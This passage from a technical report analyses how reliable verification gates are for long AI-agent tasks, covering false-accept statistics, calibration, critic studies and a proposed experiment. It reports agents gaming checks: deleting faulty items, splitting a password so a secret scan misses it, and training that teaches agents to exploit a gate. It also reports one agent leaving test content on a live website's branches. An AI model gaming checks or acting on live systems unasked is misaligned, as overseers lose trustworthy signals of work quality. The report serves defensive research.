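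The zero was evidence only that the repairs had dealt with the first family of faults. A team should therefore hold back at least one family until the gates are final. It should also report a separate rate for each family, because an average across families depends on the share of faults from each.

Wrong labels and missing verdicts can distort the rates too. The gates at first seemed to accept 21 of 67 faulty results, but seven of those met their requirements. For example, deleting the body of a test does not violate a rule against fixed waiting times. In an earlier round, 84 of 233 checks ended with "could not run" and were not counted, which made the false-accept rate look perfect.

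### How many faults a claim of 1 in 1,000 needs

If a stack accepts bad segments at rate A, it catches all of N independent faults with probability (1 − A)ᴺ. To claim with 95% confidence that A is below 0.001, this probability must be at most 0.05 when A is 0.001:

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The test needs 2,995 faults if the stack makes no false accepts, about 4,740 if it makes one, and about 6,290 if it makes two. To have a good chance of passing, the stack must also have a much lower error rate than the one claimed. A stack that accepts 1 bad segment in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 faults without a false accept.

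Long tasks require evidence of error rates this low because every accepted segment has to be good. With the migration's agent and a 95% target, A can be at most 4.9% for 20 modules, and testing the gate on 60 faults without a false accept would support that. For 1,000 modules, A can be at most 0.097%, which would take about 3,100 faults without a false accept to support. The number of test faults needed to verify a gate grows in proportion to the task length, while the number of checks per gate grows only with its logarithm.

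Collecting natural mistakes takes even more work. With p = 0.95, someone would have to inspect about 60,000 modules to find 2,995 bad ones. Planting many variations of a few faults is quicker but gives much less information. If 3,000 faults consist of ten kinds with 300 variations each, and verdicts within a kind have a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about

3,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.1) ≈ 97

independent faults. Nor can a team measure one checker on 200 faults and use the binomial formula to predict a stack of 21. The prediction would rest on the very independence that the test needs to examine.

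### When the agent adapts to the gate

Measured error rates go out of date when someone trains an agent on work that passed the gate, or picks the agent version that passes most often. Both practices favor good work, but they also favor bad work that the gate tends to accept.

Suppose the chance x that a check accepts a bad module follows the Beta distribution used earlier, with a mean of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.2. In each round of training, the agent learns to produce the kinds of work that a single check accepted. The false-accept rate then rises from 20% to 36% after one round, 47% after two and 54% after three. The agent also improves, and after three rounds only about 1 in 400 of its modules is bad. After another check, about 1 in 680 accepted modules is bad, compared with about 1 in 1,860 if the false-accept rate had stayed at 20%.

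In this model, training only changes how often existing kinds of work appear. A real agent may also discover new ways to pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues asked five coding agents to write edits that met a requirement literally but defeated its purpose. The agents could not see the gates, but their edits exposed 16 defects. Some agents deleted the item at fault instead of repairing it, and others split a password into two strings so that a scan for secrets missed it. None of these agents had trained against the gates, so the experiment shows that loopholes exist but does not measure how quickly training would find them.

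The agent should not be able to edit the checker's code or test settings. It also helps to keep one checker out of training and selection, and to measure its false-accept rate on the new agent's mistakes. If that rate stays the same while the training gate's rate rises, the agent has probably learned to exploit the gate.

### What sequential calibration guarantees

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, turn a verifier's step-by-step scores into a rule for stopping an agent's run. After step t, the rule computes

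Mₜ = (probability of the scores so far in a failing run) / (probability of the same scores in a successful run).

It stops the run once Mₜ reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability that Mₜ ever reaches that level in a successful run is at most α. This holds for any number of steps, even if they are not independent.

This limits false rejects over the whole run, but not false accepts. With α at 0.5 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several look-ups, e-valuator stopped 48% of successful runs and let 19% of failing ones continue to the end.

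The two probabilities are unknown, so e-valuator estimates their ratio from labelled runs and can use a second group of labelled runs to set the threshold. The guarantee then holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, over the choice of labelled runs. A few hundred were enough in the experiments, but they must come from the same setting as the later runs being checked. Sadhuka and colleagues warn that restarting bad runs, as a gate with retries does, may break the assumptions.

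One could limit false accepts by accepting a run only if its evidence of success exceeds a level that failing runs rarely reach. To keep the false accept rate to 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, one would need at least 2,995 failing runs to set that level.

Calibration also doesn't protect against new kinds of fault. Zheng and colleagues calibrated a gate to allow at most 5% unsafe actions, and it allowed 1.9% on test tasks with familiar kinds of fault. When they left a kind of fault out of the calibration and tested on it, the rate rose to 16% for one kind and 26% for another.

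### Dividing the budget

Zheng and colleagues also compared ways to allocate resources to checks. They counted a check on the old source as 1 unit, a check on the fresh source as 3, an exact rule as 2 and a decision by a person as 10.

| Policy | Unsafe actions, share of all tasks | Sent to a person | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, old source | 33.2% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Majority of three checks, old source | 33.3% | 0% | 3.00 |
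| One check, fresh source | 16.5% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Mix chosen to suit each case | 5.7% | 16.6% | 3.37 |
| Exact rule, then fresh source | 0.8% | 56.2% | 8.82 |

A single check on fresh data cost as much as three repeated checks and halved the rate of unsafe actions. The results in the last two rows are better than they would be in practice because the simulation assumes that people never make mistakes.

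More checks of the same kind are worth adding only until shared errors dominate. With the 2% blind spot from the earlier example, going from seven checks to nine lowers A from 4.4% to 3.3%, but going from 15 to 17 lowers it only from 2.2% to 2.1%. At that point, adding a different kind of test that has a veto and catches half of the remaining bad modules would lower A to 1.1%. This test should look for faults like the planted ones that every checker accepted.

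Human review of randomly chosen modules does little for a long task. With that blind spot, about two bad modules remain among 2,000 accepted ones. If a person reviews 200 modules at random and never errs, the migration's chance of success rises only from 12% to 15%. A new automatic test that catches nine in ten of the remaining faults would alone raise it to 81%. People can do more by reviewing the planted faults that every checker missed, approving steps that the agent can't undo, and checking the specification before the work starts. An hour spent comparing the specification with current tax rules protects all 2,000 modules, compared with the one or two that may be protected by an hour of reading converted code.

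## What tests of multiple checks on agent tasks have found

Low error rates at a gate don't guarantee that an agent finishes more tasks, because the outcome also depends on what the agent does after a rejection. Several studies from 2026 measured task success directly. Three ran checks before the agent could deliver its work: *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the trials in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* that ran the verifier alongside a working agent. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead let the agent finish ten attempts and used checks to choose among them.

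The only direct tests of gating are studies in which work is accepted or rejected before delivery. Even these differ from the method described so far, because most have a single gate at the end of the whole task and none uses a majority vote.

| Study | When the checks run | Checks | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | when the agent tries to finish | 1, 2 or 4 critics | any objection sends the work back |
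| Ning and colleagues | when the agent tries to finish | 1 program or model | without acceptance, the agent continues up to twice |
| *Agent-as-a-Verifier* | during the work and at the end | many, within one verifier | every required check must hold |
| Zhang, Han and colleagues | after ten finished attempts | two investigations | a third model session picks an attempt and revises it |

### One, two and four critics

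Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested seven coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.7-Code. They ran each model three times on each of about 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a similar number from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. When an agent declared its work finished, a critic with a fresh context, always the cheaper model Qwen3.7-Plus, ran its own tests on the result. If the critic objected, the agent received its findings and revised the work.

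A single critic raised average success by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench, depending on its instructions and on how much of the agent's run it was given. Total cost rose by 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench. On 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game, human raters preferred the reviewed work without knowing which version had been reviewed.

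On Terminal-Bench, the researchers then varied the number of critics and the number of review rounds.

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | not given |
| 1 critic, 1 round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| 2 critics, 1 round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| 4 critics, 1 round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| 1 critic, up to 2 rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| 1 critic, up to 4 rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

The first critic added 5.9 points, the second 1.7, and the third and fourth together 1.4. One critic reduced the number of failed runs by about a seventh, and four critics reduced it by about a fifth. The 3.1-point gain from one critic to four could be due to chance, since each setting had about 580 runs and the standard error of the difference is roughly 2 to 3 points.

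All the critics used the same model, so they probably missed many of the same errors. In the tests with several critics, the agent also submitted its revision without another review, so extra critics could not stop a bad repair. Further rounds check the revision, but their effect varied between models. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% and lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

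The critics were most useful when they tried something the agent had not. On one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for dates in log lines, tested it and declared it finished. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the network address. The pattern missed the date, and the agent fixed the pattern. On another task, the critic found a real defect, but GLM-5.2 ran out of time before it finished the fix.

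### Rejecting work without looking at it

The same study included gates that never inspect the work. In one design, an agent that tries to finish receives a message that automated verification found the task incomplete, although no verification took place. The agent then continues working, and the gate accepts its next version. Because the gate rejects every first version, its verdict doesn't indicate whether the work is good.

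The best variant of this blind rejection also sent the message if the agent was still working after 80% of the time limit. It raised success by 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench, compared with 9.5 and 6.6 for the best critic designs. Part of a gate's apparent benefit can therefore come from making the agent work longer. The critics' main advantage was lower cost, since the blind rejection variants raised costs by 60% to 76% on Terminal-Bench and by 48% to 56% on SWE-bench.

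Much of the critics' gain on SWE-bench came from one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which improved by 14 to 21 points with a critic. Excluding that model, the four critic designs gained between 1.9 and 4.8 points on average, and the best blind rejection gained 6.7.

Milder messages had little effect. Asking the agent to look over its changes raised success by 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.5 on SWE-bench. Asking it to run the work and check the output raised success by 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench but lowered it by 0.5 on SWE-bench. That request lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's success on Terminal-Bench by 10.7 points. Rechecking can also damage good work. After one such request, Kimi-K2.7-Code pushed test content to a live website's branches, left it there and failed the task.

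### A gate that did worse than a reminder

Ning and colleagues compared gates with a simple reminder to keep working. They had two agents, DeepSeek Flash and DeepSeek Pro, carry out office tasks on copies of web services such as Linear (an issue tracker) and Box (a file store). They saved each agent's work after its first round of changes and again when it had finished, then continued from the same saved state under different policies.

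Under the neutral policy, the agent was twice told to continue checking and completing the request while preserving valid work. Under the gate policies, a checker judged the work first, and the agent continued only if the checker did not accept it. If the checker still had not accepted the work after two continuations, the gate withheld the result. The checker was either a program that DeepSeek Pro had written in advance or DeepSeek Pro itself, making a fresh judgement. The agent learned only that the checker had not accepted its work, not why.

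The table shows how many of 22 results each policy delivered correctly when it started from the partly finished work.

| Policy | DeepSeek Flash | DeepSeek Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral reminders | 20 | 22 |
| Gate with a fresh model judgement | 20 | 21 |
| Gate with a program | 17 | 16 |

For the finished work, 20 of Flash's results and all 22 of Pro's were already right. The reminders left all of these intact, but the program gate again delivered only 17 from Flash and 16 from Pro. Over both starting points, the program gate withheld 17 results, 13 of which were correct. When agents make so few errors, a gate can easily do more harm by rejecting correct results than good by catching wrong ones.

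In one case, the program contained a team's identity from the data it was written for, so it rejected issues that the agent had correctly assigned to the current team. The agent then moved two of them to the old team, and the program accepted the result. This is the danger of an outdated specification, described earlier.

In an exploratory analysis, a small test of the programs predicted this kind of trouble well. The researchers ran each program on three or four labelled outcomes, using the same starting data it would later be given as a gate. When the program judged all of these outcomes correctly, 32 of 33 cases ended with correct deliveries from both starting points, compared with 1 of 11 when it made a mistake.

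Programs and model judgements also made opposite kinds of error. The error rates below come from a separate comparison on 36 tasks, in which DeepSeek Flash wrote the programs and gave the judgements.

| Checker | Accepted failed work | Accepted correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 3.5% | 77.8% |
| Fresh model judgement | 31.7% | 98.6% |

An acceptance from the program multiplies the odds that the work is good by about 22, and an acceptance from the model by about 3. If their errors were independent, two acceptances would multiply the odds by about 69. The experiment with working agents used each kind of checker only on its own, so it does not show how well they would work together. Many of the programs' false rejections look easy to fix, since 109 of the 149 that the researchers inspected came from how the programs handled identifiers or data formats.

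### A verifier that runs alongside the agent

The trials of *Agent-as-a-Verifier* come closest to checking work in segments. As the agent works, it submits claims about what it has established. Separate model sessions list the checks each claim requires, run them and review the evidence, and an ordinary program combines the results. A claim counts as verified only if it passes every required check. If a check refutes a claim, the agent receives the counterexample the next time it calls the verifier.

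OpenAI's Codex, using the model GPT-5.6 Luna, ran each task once with the verifier and once without. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, and in CyberGym the agent must find inputs that crash vulnerable software.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without verifier | Solved with verifier | Solved only with / only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 / 0 |
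| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 / 6 |
| CyberGym, subset | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 / 3 |

None of these differences is quite significant on its own at the usual 5% level. Combined, the comparisons include 30 tasks solved only with the verifier and nine solved only without it. A split this uneven would arise by chance about once in 1,000 times.

The gain is therefore probably real, but it can be credited only to the setup as a whole. Tasks took about ten times as long with the verifier. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the setup also sent the agent back to work if it tried to stop without a certificate from the verifier, up to three times for each final claim. The agent without the verifier got no such reminder, which is a serious gap given the results with blind rejections and neutral reminders. The trials also don't separate the effect of checks during the work from that of the check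 at the end.

On one FrontierMath problem, a verifier caught an error that more work alone might not have caught. The agent first reached the same wrong number with and without the verifier, so a vote between those two answers would have confirmed the mistake. The number differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, which was too little for ordinary numerical calculation to detect. The verifier refuted the answer by mathematical analysis, and the agent corrected it.

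### Choosing among finished attempts

Experiments on selecting among an agent's attempts show how much it can help to add votes and repeat scores, although selection cannot stop an agent from building on an early mistake. In Multi-Agent Verification (Lifshitz and colleagues, 2025), several verifiers vote on different aspects of each attempt. LLM-as-a-Verifier (Kwok and colleagues, 2026) breaks a task into criteria, compares attempts in pairs on each criterion and can repeat each evaluation.

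Zhang, Han and colleagues compared LLM-as-a-Verifier with other methods, but did not include Multi-Agent Verification. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each made ten attempts at every task in five benchmarks of reports, spreadsheets, code and other office work. Each model then judged its own attempts. In VeriHarness, one session of the model investigates the points on which the attempts differ, and another tries to refute the points on which they agree. Both sessions can open source files and recalculate figures. A third session weighs their findings, chooses an attempt and revises it.

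| Method | Average score, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Average score, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote (the attempt most like the others) | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, four evaluations per comparison | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| One verifier with access to files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness with revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |
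| Always choosing the best attempt | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Majority voting added less than one point with either model. Selection with VeriHarness added more than four points and cost $1.44 per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash, about a tenth as much as LLM-as-a-Verifier. Revision costs about three times as much as selection. Neither figure includes the cost of the ten attempts.

The researchers found that voting probably did so little because the attempts often agreed on wrong values. On 434 banking, law and consulting tasks from the benchmark APEX-Agents, they compared each required figure or conclusion across the ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. All ten agreed on 917 of these items, and the benchmark's grading marked 34% of the agreed values wrong. On the 775 items where the attempts differed, at least one attempt was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

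A gate that accepted a value only when ten attempts agreed would thus have an accepted-error probability q of 0.34, so ten matching answers from one model can be weak evidence that a value is correct. This is an extreme case. The tasks were hard, with a single attempt succeeding only 36% of the time, all ten attempts came from one model, and a language model did the grading. "Agreement" also includes items that all ten attempts left out. The attempts produced answers rather than verdicts, so 34% is not a false-accept rate for checkers.

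Assigning a session to look for shared errors helped only partly. The session never refuted a value that all ten attempts had right. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step. When the researchers let the model write its own checking instructions from past failures, the new instructions for both benchmarks they tried included a warning that a recalculation matching the attempts does not confirm them.

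A second comparison, in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, covers five recorded attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The paper reports that, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, LLM-as-a-Verifier chose a successful attempt on 74 tasks and the paper's own method did so on 80. The maximum possible was 86. The strongest published version of LLM-as-a-Verifier, which uses another model, reached about 78.

In the version with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77% of LLM-as-a-Verifier's scores on the tasks with mixed results were between 0.45 and 0.55, so small differences often decided the choice. Repeating an evaluation averages out random variation in such scores, but it doesn't correct a misjudgement repeated every time. Neither comparison varied the number of repetitions, so they don't show how soon further repetitions stop helping.

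### A direct test of the scaling law

None of these experiments varies both the number of majority votes per segment and the length of the task. MAKER's million-step run used votes on answers, and Zhao and colleagues varied the segment length with a check that never makes a mistake. A fairly small experiment could test the predicted scaling directly.

A test of majority voting needs chains of 100 short segments, such as small code modules, with a hidden test for each. Suppose the agent gets 70% of segments right, and each checker wrongly accepts 20% of bad segments and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. When the vote rejects a segment, the agent discards it and starts again without seeing the reasons. Seven checkers vote on every segment in one group of 40 chains, and 15 do in another group. Each run ends at the first segment that passes the vote but fails its hidden test.

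If neither the agent nor the checkers know how long the chain is, each run also shows what would have happened on any shorter chain, so no separate short tasks are needed. The formulas for accepted work and shared blind spots predict the following success rates.

| Segments | Checks per segment | Independent checkers | 2% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 86% | 82% |
| 10 | 15 | 98% | 91% |
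| 100 | 7 | 23% | 14% |
| 100 | 15 | 83% | 38% |

With independent checkers, going from 7 checks to 15 should roughly offset a tenfold increase in length. The last row best separates the two explanations. About 33 of its 40 chains should succeed if the checkers are independent, and about 15 if they have the blind spot. With independent checkers, the experiment takes about 8,300 segment attempts and 100,000 verdicts. A later extension to 1,000 segments could use 25 checks, and the same formula predicts an 85% success rate for it.

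Looking at the individual votes would help explain a failure. When 15 independent checkers pass a bad segment, the vote is eight to seven about four times in five. When checkers with the blind spot pass one, the vote is unanimous about nine times in ten. Segments of varying difficulty would also lower the success rate, but would not by themselves produce unanimous mistakes.

The researchers should measure the error rates on separate work by the same agent and publish their predictions before the main runs. They should also include a group in which the gate rejects segments at random, as often as the majority vote does. If rejection alone doesn't affect the quality of the agent's work, these chains should last only about three segments, so this group would take little compute. If they last much longer, the rejections are improving the agent's work, as the blind rejections on Terminal-Bench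 and SWE-bench seem to have done.
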